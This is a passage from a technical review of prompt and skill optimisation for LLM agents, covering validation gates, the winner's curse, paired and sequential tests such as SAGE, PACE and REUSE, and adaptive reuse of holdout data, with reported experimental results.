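Returning to the best earlier prompt whenever a new one scores lower can make the search more stable, but it can also make it settle too early. In the same paper's tests on six benchmarks, this rule made results more repeatable but lowered the average from 73.0% to 72.4%. On algebra, all five runs had the same test score, probably because the search kept returning to a single prompt. Most of the overall loss came from a question-classification task, where the rule lowered accuracy from 81.9% to 77.4%.

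The paper's own method, TSGD-M, keeps all earlier prompts with a running average of their validation scores. In each round it adds random noise to these averages and shortlists the top few prompts, usually five. The noise gives weaker prompts some chance of being selected. One version tests the shortlist on a fresh batch of validation tasks and revises the winner. The other writes the new prompt in blocks and picks a shortlisted prompt at random to guide each block. The paper calls this momentum, but it is more like GEPA's pool of candidates than adding up past steps.

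With TextGrad, the two versions averaged 74.1% and 74.6%. The paper reports gains of 1.7 and 2.2 points over TextGrad with the return rule. TextGrad without that rule is a better baseline, and the gains over it are 1.2 and 1.6 points. The version that writes in blocks varied less between runs than this better baseline on five of the six benchmarks, while the other version did so on only two. The evidence for better stability is therefore much stronger for the version that writes in blocks.

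*STEVE* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) traces instability to two causes. Feedback on questions the agent already answers correctly can lead to harmful edits. Using only feedback on failures can fill the prompt with special procedures that confuse the agent on easier questions. In one example, editing without any check first raised accuracy from 74.1% to 88.9%, but by the twelfth step the prompt had grown to more than 1,000 tokens and accuracy had dropped to 73.2%.

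STEVE writes feedback from four failed questions at a time and generates three candidate prompts. It tests each candidate on those four questions and on 20 that the starting prompt answered correctly. A candidate's score is the share of the four it fixes, minus a penalty weight times any drop in accuracy on the 20. STEVE accepts the best candidate if its score is above zero. The penalty weight rises from 1.5 at the first step to 2.6 at the twelfth. A prompt that fixes one failed question can therefore break up to three of the 20 and still be accepted at the first step, but only one at the twelfth.

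This rule makes damaging edits less likely but does not guarantee that the search will stop. STEVE draws a new sample of easy questions at each step, so the bound on accepted edits does not apply. The rising penalty also never blocks a prompt that breaks none of the sampled questions. The pool of easy questions is fixed at the start, so if an early edit fixes a hard question, a later edit can break it again without a penalty.

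Xu, Li and colleagues tested the parts of STEVE with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the agent's model and GPT-4o as the optimiser. The table gives accuracy in percent on school mathematics (GSM8K), general-knowledge reasoning (StrategyQA) and counting objects:

| Version | GSM8K | StrategyQA | Object counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 76.3 | 88.7 | 77.9 |
| Full STEVE | 86.2 | 93.2 | 95.7 |
| No check on easy questions | 84.1 | 91.5 | 92.2 |
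| Feedback from all questions | 82.5 | 90.1 | 87.1 |
| Feedback from correct answers only | 76.5 | 86.8 | 76.1 |

Removing the check lowered scores by 1.7 to 3.5 points, but the final prompts still scored well above the starting ones. The collapse in the single example was therefore not typical of the final results, perhaps because STEVE chooses its final prompt from all steps using separate validation questions. The benefit of learning only from failures is harder to judge. The version that used feedback from all questions has scores identical to those reported for ordinary TextGrad, so it may also have lacked the check.

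With the newer models GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4, STEVE beat TextGrad by 8 points on a harder counting task and by 10 on a task about geometric shapes. Judging by the scores, each test probably had 50 questions, so these leads would be four and five questions. On 1,009 school mathematics problems and 800 programming problems, the leads were only 0.1 and 0.5 points.

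## The validation gate: deciding whether to keep one edit

STEVE's check on easy questions is a specialised validation gate. SkillOpt and many other systems use a simpler rule, greedy acceptance, which keeps any edit that raises the average validation score. On a small validation set, this rule keeps many edits that scored higher only by luck and discards some good ones.

### The case for separate tasks

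Shen and colleagues base their argument for a gate on two results from statistical learning theory. Each limits how far an agent's true error rate can exceed a measured one. For the training tasks, the limit is

true error ≤ training error + O( β + √( ln(1/δ) / N ) )

Here N is the number of training tasks, δ is the chance that the limit fails, and O( ) leaves out constant factors. The term β measures how sensitive the optimiser is to single tasks, as the average change in the agent's score on a new task if the optimiser had worked without one of its training tasks. If one spreadsheet task needs the number 47 in cell C9 and the optimiser model writes exactly that into the skill, the edit raises β, because the rule would not exist without that task. A rule about writing fixed values draws on many failures and would still be written if any one of them were removed.

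For m validation tasks that played no part in writing the skill, the limit is

true error ≤ validation error + O( √( ln(1/δ) / m ) )

β has disappeared, because the optimiser can't fit a skill to tasks it has never seen. Shen and colleagues therefore criticise SkillCAT and two other systems for checking edits on copies or subsets of the tasks that prompted them.

The validation bound, as printed, covers a single skill that someone picked before seeing its score. A gate picks from several candidates, which gives luck more chances. For K candidates, all written in advance, ln(1/δ) has to become ln(K/δ), because the risk δ has to cover K possible errors instead of one. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, supplies the missing constant and makes the last term √( ln(K/δ) / 2m ). With δ = 0.05, this comes to the following number of percentage points:

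| Validation tasks (m) | 1 candidate | 10 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27 | 36 | 44 |
| 100 | 12 | 16 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The bound depends much less on the number of candidates than on the number of tasks. With 20 tasks and ten candidates, it allows a skill that scores 70% in validation to have a true success rate of 34%. This is a worst-case limit, so typical errors are smaller. The correction also assumes that every candidate exists before validation starts, but in a loop, later candidates depend on earlier scores.

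Neither bound shows that a gate leads to a better skill. The optimiser can't learn from tasks in the validation set. If β is small, the training score may even be more precise than the validation score, because training sets are often larger (twice as large in SkillOpt's default split). Measuring β would mean repeating the optimisation many times, leaving out a different task each time.

In Shen and colleagues' pilot, a single round of unvalidated edits beat the full SkillOpt on two benchmarks but left the spreadsheet agent below its starting score. A gate would probably have prevented that loss, but it could not have improved the two successes. With a gate and ten batches, SkillOpt-Lite later did much better on spreadsheets. Part of that gain must come from more attempts, as in Melcer and colleagues' puzzle experiments, where validation helped mainly by picking the best of several candidates.

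Other ablations also favour checking edits on separate tasks. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026) describes a system that checks each new skill's format, has a model review its content, and replays it on held-out tasks. Removing the replay lowered the success rate by 10 points, the largest loss in the ablation. The benchmark's name, Event-50, suggests it has 50 tasks, so the difference may be only five tasks. The other checks examine only what a skill contains, so they can miss a well-written skill that makes the agent worse.

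*GRASP* (2026) tests whether any method benefits from a gate by adding the same one to five other methods on MedAgentBench, a set of medical-records tasks, with five runs each. The gate improved results on tasks like those in the validation set. The gains carried over to other tasks only when the optimiser edited a text of limited size and could change or delete old passages. In GRASP's own system, allowing only additions lowered the score by 8.6 points, and removing the size limit lowered it by 7.0.

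### How luck gets an edit accepted

Suppose an agent succeeds on 50% of tasks, and an edit doesn't change its true ability. The program runs the old and new versions on 30 validation tasks, with every outcome independent. The two versions tie about 10% of the time and are equally likely to score higher otherwise, so the new version scores higher than the old one about 45% of the time even though the edit is useless.

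Now suppose the optimiser model writes ten such edits, none of which has any effect, and the program keeps the highest-scoring one. Each score has a standard error of 9.1 points, and the highest of ten independent scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value. The highest-scoring edit therefore beats the current skill 88% of the time, with an average reported gain of 14 points, an overestimate known as the winner's curse.

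Real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the rest. Let s be the spread of the candidates' true effects and e the error in each measurement. If both follow normal distributions, the winner's gain is on average too high by

e² / (s² + e²) × √( s² + e² ) × κ

where κ depends on the number of candidates and is 1.54 for ten. With s = 0, this gives the 14 points above. If the candidates' true effects vary as much as the noise, so that s is also 9.1, and the average edit is neutral, the winner reports a gain of about 20 points and really delivers about ten.

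On average, edits seldom leave performance unchanged. Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own one-sentence instructions for classifying questions, sorting bank customers' messages and solving school mathematics problems. They also scored every rewrite on 600 held-out questions. The first rewrite often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the instruction they would replace. When most edits don't help, testing even a single candidate can give a misleading result. For example, if an edit lowers the true success rate by nine points and the measured change has a standard error of nine points, the edit will pass a greedy gate 16% of the time. When it passes, the measured gain will average about five points.

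The formula roughly predicted the size of the overstatement for first acceptances, before any other decision had used the validation set. With 16 validation tasks, accepted rewrites overstated their gains by 9.1 points on average, and the prediction was 9.0. With 64 tasks the figures were 3.2 and 3.8, and with 256 they were 0.1 and 1.3. Predictions for individual settings were less accurate. On one classification task with 16 validation questions, the overstatement was 1.9 points and the prediction was 5.9.

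### Comparing two skills task by task

The example of 30 tasks treated all outcomes as independent, as if the two versions had run on different tasks. Running both on the same tasks removes some of the noise. Only tasks that one version solves and the other fails help show which is better. If two equally good versions get different outcomes on a fraction q of n tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of √(q/n). If outcomes are independent and each version succeeds half the time, q is 0.5 and the standard error on 30 tasks is 12.9 percentage points. If outcomes differ on 20% of tasks, it falls to 8.2 points.

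*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) applies this to an agent that edits itself overnight. The edited agent and the previous night's version do the same tasks with the same random seeds, and the agent receives the difference in results with its standard error. Full episodes are long, so the agent can also test just the first few steps of many tasks in the time it would take to complete a few. Without this procedure, the agent had been testing on a handful of tasks and treating chance differences as real effects.

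A paired comparison also shows damage that an average hides. An edit that fixes nine tasks and breaks seven has the same net gain as one that fixes two and breaks none. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) replaces SkillOpt's gate with one that counts wins (tasks that only the new skill solves) and losses (tasks that only the old one solves). If an edit makes no difference, a win is as likely as a loss. SAGE accepts an edit only if a record at least as good as the one observed would be unlikely under that assumption. Five wins and no losses would happen by chance 3% of the time, while at least five wins in eight disagreements would happen 36% of the time. SAGE can also count a loss more heavily than a win, and it rejects edits that break too large a share of the tasks the old skill solved.

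### PACE

An ordinary test of this kind needs a fixed number of tasks. If the program looked at the result after each task and stopped as soon as it seemed convincing, false acceptances would become more common. Shawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposes a test that allows stopping at any point:

1. Run the current and edited prompts on the same validation task, and ignore the task if they tie.
2. Start with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bet half of it on each remaining task. A win for the edited prompt multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5.
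3. Accept the edit as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α. With α = 0.05, this is 20.
4. Reject the edit if the tasks run out first.

If the edit is no better than the current prompt, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so they don't raise the wealth on average. A gambler who starts such a game with 1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the game lasts, so the program may check the wealth after every task.

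Eight straight wins are enough, since 1.5⁸ is 25.6, while seven give only 17.1. An ordinary exact test with a fixed number of tasks needs fewer wins:

| Losses | Wins needed, exact test at 5% | Wins needed, PACE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 1 | 7 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 11 |
| 3 | 10 | 13 |
| 5 | 13 | 16 |

This strictness makes small gains hard to detect. Suppose an edit wins on 15% of tasks and loses on 5%, a true gain of ten points. PACE would typically need about 23 disagreements, or about 115 tasks, to accept it. If the edit instead wins on 12% and loses on 8%, a true gain of four points, PACE has a less than one-half chance of accepting it, even with unlimited tasks. Betting half the wealth works well for large gains, but with this edit the losses shrink the wealth faster than the wins rebuild it. A smaller bet would eventually detect the gain, but PACE would then need more than eight straight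 wins to accept an edit even when the gain is obvious.

Shawn tested PACE on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. These models solved school mathematics problems while another model edited their prompt. The validation set had 40 problems. An accepted edit counted as a false acceptance if it did not raise accuracy on a separate audit set of 120 problems.

In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it gave a large real gain. Over five runs per model, the greedy rule accepted three or more edits per run, and 30% to 42% of these acceptances were false. PACE accepted only the removal. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules gained about 57 points. With the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE gained 74 points with little variation, while the greedy rule gained 54 on average and varied widely because it accepted a few harmful edits. An ordinary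 paired test did as well as PACE, so the early stopping mainly saved evaluations. PACE used about 18% fewer than the greedy rule.

Gains of 57 or 74 points are easy to find. When Shawn planted a milder instruction whose removal raised the score by 18 points, the greedy rule gained all 18 and PACE gained 14.

The other experiment had no large improvement to find, and the agent answered with some randomness, as deployed agents usually do. The greedy rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of them were false, a count that includes edits that left accuracy unchanged. PACE accepted fewer than one edit per run. Under the greedy rule, the smallest model lost 4.9 points, while the largest lost nothing even though every edit it accepted was false. The audit ran without randomness, so it could have missed edits that helped only when answers were random, as they were during validation.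 The experiment is good evidence that greedy acceptance keeps many useless edits, but much weaker evidence that these edits do serious harm.

PACE's 5% limit on false acceptances applies to a single decision about one edit. Over 20 useless edits, the expected number of false acceptances could be as high as one. Guarantees for a whole run need other methods. Hu and Tang add that even the limit for a single decision fails if the program picks the best of several candidates and then tests it on the tasks used to pick it.

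### Requiring a minimum gain

HarnessOpt protects against noise in a simpler way, by requiring a minimum gain (a "dead band") unless partial-credit scores improve. On a small task set, this margin has to be wide to filter out much noise. If two equally good versions disagree on 20% of tasks, keeping false acceptances to 5% takes a margin of about 13 points on 30 tasks and about 4 points on 300. With the 13-point margin, an edit that truly adds five points would pass only about 15% of the time. Partial-credit scores can recover some of these edits, because they distinguish a nearly correct workbook from an empty one, but any extra way to pass also lets through more edits that scored well by luck.

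The best margin also depends on how good the proposals are. Hu and Tang derive the one that gives the largest expected improvement from a single decision. If candidates' true effects average μ and vary by s, and the measurement error is e, the program should require a gain above

−μ × e² / s²

This assumes normal distributions and errors that are independent across candidates. When the average proposal is neutral, the margin is zero and greedy acceptance is the best rule. When the average proposal lowers the score by five points, with s = 5 and e = 8, the margin should be almost 13 points. With four times as many tasks, e falls to 4 and the margin to about three points. A band that depends only on the number of tasks will therefore be too strict for a good optimiser model or too lenient for a poor one.

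### Whether stricter gates produce better agents

Avoiding false acceptances is useful only if the final agent improves. On this the evidence conflicts.

Wang, Xia and colleagues ran SkillOpt with the old gate and with SAGE on five benchmarks and four models, using the same number of proposed edits under each gate. The final score was higher with SAGE in all 20 settings, by 8.7 points on average. Counting wins and losses on each task contributed 6.2 points of that gain, and the significance test added the other 2.5. Under the old gate, accepted edits broke up to 46% of the tasks the agent had been solving. With SAGE, they broke none on three of the benchmarks. A gate that accepted nothing would also break no tasks, so the final scores are more meaningful.

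Those scores have no error bars, and some of the largest gains are on LiveMath and OfficeQA, where SkillOpt's usual data split leaves very few validation tasks. Starting from the same skill, SAGE accepts only edits that the old gate would also accept. Its 15-point gain on LiveMath therefore means that either the extra edits the old gate accepted did a great deal of harm, or the runs differed by luck. That much harm would be a little surprising, because Yang and colleagues found that SkillOpt's validation and test scores moved together on three benchmarks.

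Hu and Tang ran a more careful test and found no benefit over greedy acceptance. They fixed their hypotheses in advance and ran each rule eight times in each of four settings. On question classification with 16 validation tasks, an ordinary paired test at the 5% level ended 7.4 points below greedy acceptance with one model and 12.3 points below with the other. Greedy acceptance had gained about 14 points with each model, so using the paired test lost most of that improvement. Two other rules did slightly worse than greedy acceptance on average, though either difference could be chance. One adjusted its threshold using a pilot run, and the other chose a candidate on half of the validation tasks and confirmed it on the rest.

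Greedy acceptance did little lasting damage in these runs. Hu and Tang had expected it to make the agent worse on one task, sorting bank messages, but the agent finished only 0.6 points below its starting score, well within the noise. The greedy rule also becomes stricter over time, because an edit accepted with a lucky score raises the score that the next edit must beat.

The starting point probably explains part of the disagreement. Hu and Tang's models began with one-sentence instructions, so the first rewrite offered a large gain, but a strict test on 16 tasks could easily reject it. When they started a newer model from a good instruction, only 5% of its rewrites for question classification improved the score, and the average rewrite lowered it by 14 points. A strict gate is much more useful there. For a developer with a poor starting skill and 20 validation tasks, a significance test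 may do more harm than good. For one who already has a good agent, two extra solved tasks are too little evidence to accept an edit.

### Doing without a gate

Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity is Enough*, do not use a separate validation set. They reason that companies often have few labelled examples, so a validation set would be too small to choose between versions reliably and would leave fewer examples to learn from. In their system, ReAPO, an optimiser agent runs the whole training set, reads the worst attempts and revises the prompts, for five or six rounds. If the training score falls, it normally goes back to the earlier prompts. ReAPO then returns the version with the highest training score.

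With GPT-4.1 Mini in both roles, ReAPO roughly matched GEPA on five of six public benchmarks and fell behind on the sixth, which is about protecting private information. ReAPO used about 4,500 attempts and GEPA about 23,600. Dumitrescu and colleagues see "no systematic evidence" of overfitting in the test scores. They also found that the prompts mostly contain general procedures, such as a reminder to check how the agent calculates a sample variance.

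This is plausible for their setting. The training sets had 45 to 150 tasks, the choice was among six or seven versions, and the optimiser had instructions not to copy examples. In Shen and colleagues' training bound, general procedures keep β small. However, the experiments compare ReAPO with GEPA, not with a gated version of ReAPO, so they can't show whether validation would have raised the scores.

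Some of ReAPO's results suggest that a validation gate would have helped. On a task that routes customer requests, with GPT-4.1 Mini as the agent's model, the revised prompts scored higher than the starting prompt in training but lower on the test set. The starting prompt's test score was 79.8%, compared with 76.3% for ReAPO's prompt and 72.3% for the prompt from a variant whose optimiser received only average scores. On meeting scheduling, the same variant lowered the score from 51.4% to 36.1%. ReAPO could have returned the starting prompt, so the prompt it chose should have scored at least as well in training. Even a moderate-sized validation set would probably have revealed the 15-point drop. With full traces, the optimiser raised the meeting score to 71.1%, so omitting the gate seems riskiest when the optimiser has little information on which to base its diagnosis.

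Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, keep the validation set but let the optimiser agent override the scores. In their system, ReASearch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 decides when to run training tasks, when to request an average validation score and which prompt to return. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, a simple starting prompt was still among the best in validation after 16 candidates. The agent then combined parts of its best training prompt with some fixes and submitted the result without validating it. This prompt scored 52.0% on the test, compared with 49.3% for the best-validated prompt. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent's accumulated understanding was a more reliable guide than the validation scores.

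The gap is too small to support that. The 150 answers come from five attempts at each of 30 problems, and 2.7 points is a difference of four answers. If the answers were independent, each score would have a standard error of about 4 points. Repeated attempts at the same problem give less information than independent answers would, so the uncertainty about new problems is larger. Comparing the prompts only on these 30 problems cancels differences in difficulty, but the agent's randomness remains. If the variance of a single attempt averages 0.1, the gap has a standard error of 3.7 points, so two equally good prompts would often differ by 2.7 points.

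The agent also took validation into account. Earlier in the run, it had added mathematical advice that raised the training score from 60% to 66.7%, but the validation score was 50.2%, compared with 51.1% for the starting prompt. It recorded a permanent lesson that such additions hurt on new problems and began simplifying its prompts. That lesson may be right, but the difference in validation scores was only two answers out of 225. The agent was more careful on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining information from different documents. It validated its best prompt a second time, got a score 4.2 points lower, and decided to trust only consistent gains of three to five points, in effect setting its own minimum-gain band.

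Overruling validation would make more sense if it often discarded good prompts. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) tests this on 12 optimisation runs for detecting toxic text in several languages, scoring every candidate on 1,000 test examples. The best candidate in each run appeared to beat validation's choice by 2.1 points on average. But picking the highest of 5 to 17 test scores reintroduces the winner's curse. When the best candidate was picked using half of the test examples and compared with validation's choice on the other half, the advantage disappeared, and the uncertainty range excluded a loss of more than 1.1 points from keeping validation's choice.

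## Reusing the same validation set many times

A validation gate usually tests many edits on the same tasks, and later candidates build on the edits it accepted. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways such a run can promote an edit that doesn't help. Picking the best of several candidates favours those that scored well by luck, which is the winner's curse. Testing over many rounds gives unhelpful edits more opportunities to pass by chance. Later candidates also depend on how earlier ones scored on the same tasks, which can cause adaptive overfitting.

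The winner's curse and repeated testing would produce errors even if every round used fresh tasks. A developer can correct for both by requiring stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. This correction does not remove adaptive overfitting, which comes only from reusing the same tasks.

### Why counting the tests is not enough

The usual corrections assume that every candidate was written before anyone saw a score. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how badly these corrections can fail when that assumption is false. It studies machine-learning competitions, such as those hosted by Kaggle. Competitors upload answers for examples whose correct labels are hidden, and a public leaderboard shows how each upload scored on some of those examples.

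Suppose the leaderboard uses 4,000 yes-or-no labels, and a competitor who knows nothing about the problem uploads 400 lists of random guesses. The best of the 400 will score about 52.3%. Hoeffding's inequality, corrected for 401 tests, allows for an error of 3.4 percentage points, so anyone who applied the correction would see that this score is consistent with guessing.

The competitor then discards every list that scored below 50% and combines the others by majority vote on each label. Each remaining list agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small agreements, so the combined list scores about 57%. On new examples it would still be right half the time. The error of this 401st upload is therefore seven points, twice what the correction allows, because the competitor used the 400 earlier scores to write it. With k uploads and n labels, the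 error from this attack grows in proportion to √(k/n), while the error from picking the best of k lists written in advance grows only as √(log k / n).

An optimiser model can do something similar by accident. Suppose a gate with 30 tasks accepts two useless rules about checking dates because the agent happened to pass one more task with each. If the optimiser model then writes more rules about dates because the gate accepted those two, it is fitting the new candidates to a quirk of those 30 tasks.

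### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

One remedy is to limit how much the optimiser can learn from each answer. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) began the formal study of this idea. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, then applied it to a validation set, which they call a holdout. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the holdout. The analyst can study the training data freely, and for each candidate the algorithm does the following:

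1. Calculate the candidate's average score on the training data and on the holdout.
2. If the difference is below a threshold, to which the algorithm adds random noise, return the training score.
3. Otherwise, return the holdout score with some noise added, and deduct one from a budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

With a threshold of five points, if a skill scores 80% in training and 78% on the holdout, the answer would normally be 80%, and the analyst would learn only that the two scores are close. A skill that lists the training answers might score 95% in training and 60% on the holdout, and the answer would be about 60%. The noise provides differential privacy, which means changing any one holdout task can barely change the probability of any answer. The analyst therefore can't learn enough about individual tasks to fit them.

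The number of candidates that Thresholdout can check grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them overfit the training data. But the constants in the proof are so large that keeping 100 answers within ten points of the truth, with 95% confidence, would take about 1.4 million holdout tasks, even with the smallest possible budget. The algorithm probably performs much better than the proof guarantees, but the guarantee doesn't help a developer who has 30 or even 3,000 tasks.

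The Ladder gives less information. It reports only the best score so far, and updates it only when a candidate beats it by more than a fixed step, rounding the new score to the nearest multiple of that step. Suppose the step is five points and the best score is 60%. If a candidate scores 63%, the Ladder still reports 60%. If a candidate scores 67%, it reports 65%, and the next improvement has to exceed 70%.

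This limits the number of possible exchanges. A score can't pass 100%, so with five-point steps it can rise only about 20 times. Every answer can be reconstructed from the rounds in which the score rose and the values it reached. If the answers fit into b bits, there are at most 2^b possible exchanges, each leading to a particular next candidate. Correcting for all these candidates, not just the ones the analyst tried, makes the statistics valid again. This is called a description-length argument. For the Ladder, it gives an error of at most about (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) after k submissions, which grows far more slowly with k than √(k/n).

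Blum and Hardt also give a version that has no fixed step and instead requires a gain of more than one standard error on a paired comparison. They describe this test as mainly heuristic, because the candidates still depend on the data. In their simulated attack on 4,000 labels, this version kept the error to about what picking the best of the random lists would have produced.

They then replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition. The original leaderboard had hardly overfitted, and the Ladder's ranking was almost the same. They suggest that competitors are in effect running the Ladder themselves if they use the leaderboard only to check whether their latest entry scores well above their previous best.

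A greedy gate is like a Ladder with no minimum step if the optimiser model receives only the program's decision to accept or reject each edit. SkillOpt also gives the model the drop in score from a rejected edit.

### REUSE: an error budget for every possible history

Sun and colleagues apply the counting argument to self-improvement loops in a method called REUSE. The optimiser can use its training and development data without restriction, but the only feedback it receives from the validation tasks is which candidate, if any, the program promoted in each round. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) had earlier proposed yes-or-no answers for testing scientific hypotheses.

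Suppose the optimiser writes one candidate per round. By the third round there are four possible histories: the program promoted neither earlier candidate, only the first, only the second, or both. The optimiser's third candidate can depend on which of these happened, but on nothing else about the validation tasks. A test that allows for all four possible candidates is therefore valid whichever one the optimiser writes.

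With K candidates per round, p promotions can occur in the first t − 1 rounds in C(t − 1, p) × K^p ways, where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose the p rounds. Let α be the acceptable probability of even one false promotion in the entire run. REUSE gives each comparison in round t, after p promotions, an error budget of

δ(t, p) = α × w(t) × v(p) / [ C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1) ]

w(t) = 1 / [ t(t + 1) ]  and  v(p) = 1 / [ (p + 1)(p + 2) ]

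The extra factor of K covers the candidates in the current round. The weights w and v each add up to 1, so the budgets for all rounds, histories and candidates total at most α. By default, half of each budget goes to an exact test of wins against losses, like SAGE's, and the other half goes to a lower bound on the size of the gain.

For the first round with one candidate and α = 0.05, both weights are 1/2, so δ is 0.0125 and the test's threshold is 0.00625. If the edit made no difference, the probability of seven wins and no losses would be 0.0078, which is above the threshold, and the probability of eight wins and no losses would be 0.0039, which is below it. The candidate therefore needs eight wins and no losses, a gain of 27 percentage points on 30 tasks. PACE also needs eight straight wins, but its limit covers only one decision.

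The requirement rises quickly as the run goes on:

| Round | Earlier promotions | Wins needed with no losses, 1 candidate per round | Wins needed with no losses, 8 candidates per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| 10 | 0 | 14 | 17 |
| 10 | 2 | 21 | 30 |
| 50 | 4 | 40 | 55 |

With 30 validation tasks and eight candidates per round, REUSE could promote a third edit in round 10 only if the current skill failed every task and the candidate solved every one.

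Larger sets make the method practical. Sun and colleagues derive that, for large n, the smallest true gain the test can reliably detect is √( 2d × ln(2/δ) / n ), where d is the share of tasks on which the two versions get different results. If d is 20% and there is one candidate per round, the smallest detectable gain in the first round is 3.2 points on 2,000 tasks and 1.4 points on 10,000. In round 10, after two promotions, it is 5.4 points on 2,000 tasks and 2.4 points on 10,000.

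Some of this strictness is unavoidable in the worst case. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of threshold rules, an optimiser that sees only promotion decisions can force a false promotion if the thresholds rise much more slowly than theirs. The strategy in the proof combines changes that happened to suit the validation tasks, much like the majority vote on the leaderboard. An ordinary optimiser model does not search this way, so it may do well under a much looser rule.

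### 200 rounds on Covertype

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a dataset for predicting forest type from map data. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes per round to a classification pipeline, such as a new learning rate or a different set of input columns. The test did not include editing an agent's prompts, though the method would apply to them too.

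Each run lasted 200 rounds, and the team made 30 runs for each combination of promotion rule and validation set size. They estimated true gains on 50,000 examples that no rule had used, and counted a promotion as false if its estimated gain was zero or negative. The table shows gains over the starting pipeline in percentage points, and the total number of false promotions across the 30 runs.

| Promotion rule | True gain, n = 2,000 | Promotions per run, n = 2,000 | False promotions, n = 2,000 | True gain, n = 10,000 | False promotions, n = 10,000 |
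|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy best of 8 | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 | 7.19 | 71 |
| Paired test at 5%, in the style of PACE | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 | 7.23 | 3 |
| Paired test corrected for 1,600 comparisons | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 | 6.90 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 | 7.19 | 0 |

With 2,000 validation examples, 19% of the greedy rule's promotions were false and REUSE made no false promotions, but their final pipelines were equally good. The greedy rule's worst false promotion lowered true accuracy by only 0.89 points. After 200 rounds, the validation set overstated the greedy rule's total gain by 0.43 points with 2,000 examples and by 0.15 points with 10,000.

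The available settings may also have limited how good any pipeline could get. No run under the seven other rules gained more than 7.44 points, so a run that accepted a bad edit had plenty of rounds to catch up.

These results provide little evidence about adaptive overfitting in particular. The paired test that corrects for 1,600 comparisons, but not for adaptive overfitting, also made no false promotions. The winner's curse and repeated testing could explain most of the greedy rule's errors.

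REUSE's high final score is also largely due to its development set of 20,000 examples. It used this set to improve drafts and submitted only the promising ones for validation, about four per run in a later experiment with the same settings. The other rules used the validation set in every round. When Sun and colleagues ran a version of REUSE that also used the validation set in every round, it again made no false promotions, but with 2,000 validation examples it made only one promotion per run.

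Another experiment cut the development set to 500 examples, loosened the screening and removed the validation test, so the program promoted every candidate submitted to it. This led to six false promotions in ten runs, but the final pipelines were not significantly worse than those from REUSE.

### Why reuse may do little harm

Researchers have reused public machine-learning benchmarks for years, and this seems to have misled them less than theory suggests. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, cite earlier work that built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Models scored lower on the new images, but improvements on the original images mostly carried over. They also cite a comparison of public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions, which found little sign of substantial overfitting.

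Their explanation is that successful strategies are easy to describe. A researcher may look at hundreds of scores, but what survives is often a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of model and a learning rate. Suppose the validation data can influence the final result only by selecting one of M possible descriptions, all fixed in advance. Hoeffding's inequality, corrected for M candidates as before, then limits the gap between the validation score and the true score, with probability at least 1 − δ, to

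√( ln(2M/δ) / 2n )

A recipe made of 16 yes-or-no choices has 65,536 possible versions. With 5,000 validation examples, we can be 95% confident that every version's validation score is within 3.8 points of its true score, however many scores the researcher looked at.

Bertran and colleagues tested the idea with Claude Opus agents that trained machine-learning models on eight datasets, including images, text and census records. One agent tried models, sometimes for several hundred iterations, and saw a validation score for each. A second agent compressed the best strategy so far into a summary of at most 32 tokens. A fresh agent then had to reproduce the result from the summary and the training data, without seeing the validation set or the first agent's code.

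The fresh agents came within 5% of the original validation score, or beat it, at 38 of the 41 points where the first agent had set a new best. This criterion is fairly loose, since at 94% accuracy it allows a loss of 4.7 points. However, the summaries clearly carried useful information, because agents with a blank summary did only about as well as the first agent's initial attempt. In one language-modelling run with about 30 non-default choices, a 16-token summary was enough to preserve performance, but an eight-token summary was not.

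The formal bound for a 32-token summary is still weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 examples, it allows an error of about 20 points, because it treats every 32-token string as equally likely. A bound that accounted for the probability of each summary would be tighter.

In a separate experiment, the explorer received only one bit per model, indicating whether that model beat the best so far. On all eight datasets, performance on held-out data was as good as or slightly better than with full numerical scores. The agents seem to have been choosing mostly between strategies that differed widely, where exact scores add little.

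One-bit feedback also gives a direct guarantee for the explorer's own models. With at most 50 queries and seven improvements, about 14 million histories can end in a seventh improvement. On 5,000 examples, the bound is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 points for the seventh. A tighter calculation for classification tasks gives 0.6 to 2.5 points, depending on the dataset and its size. The actual gaps between validation and held-out accuracy were 0.0 to 1.9 points.

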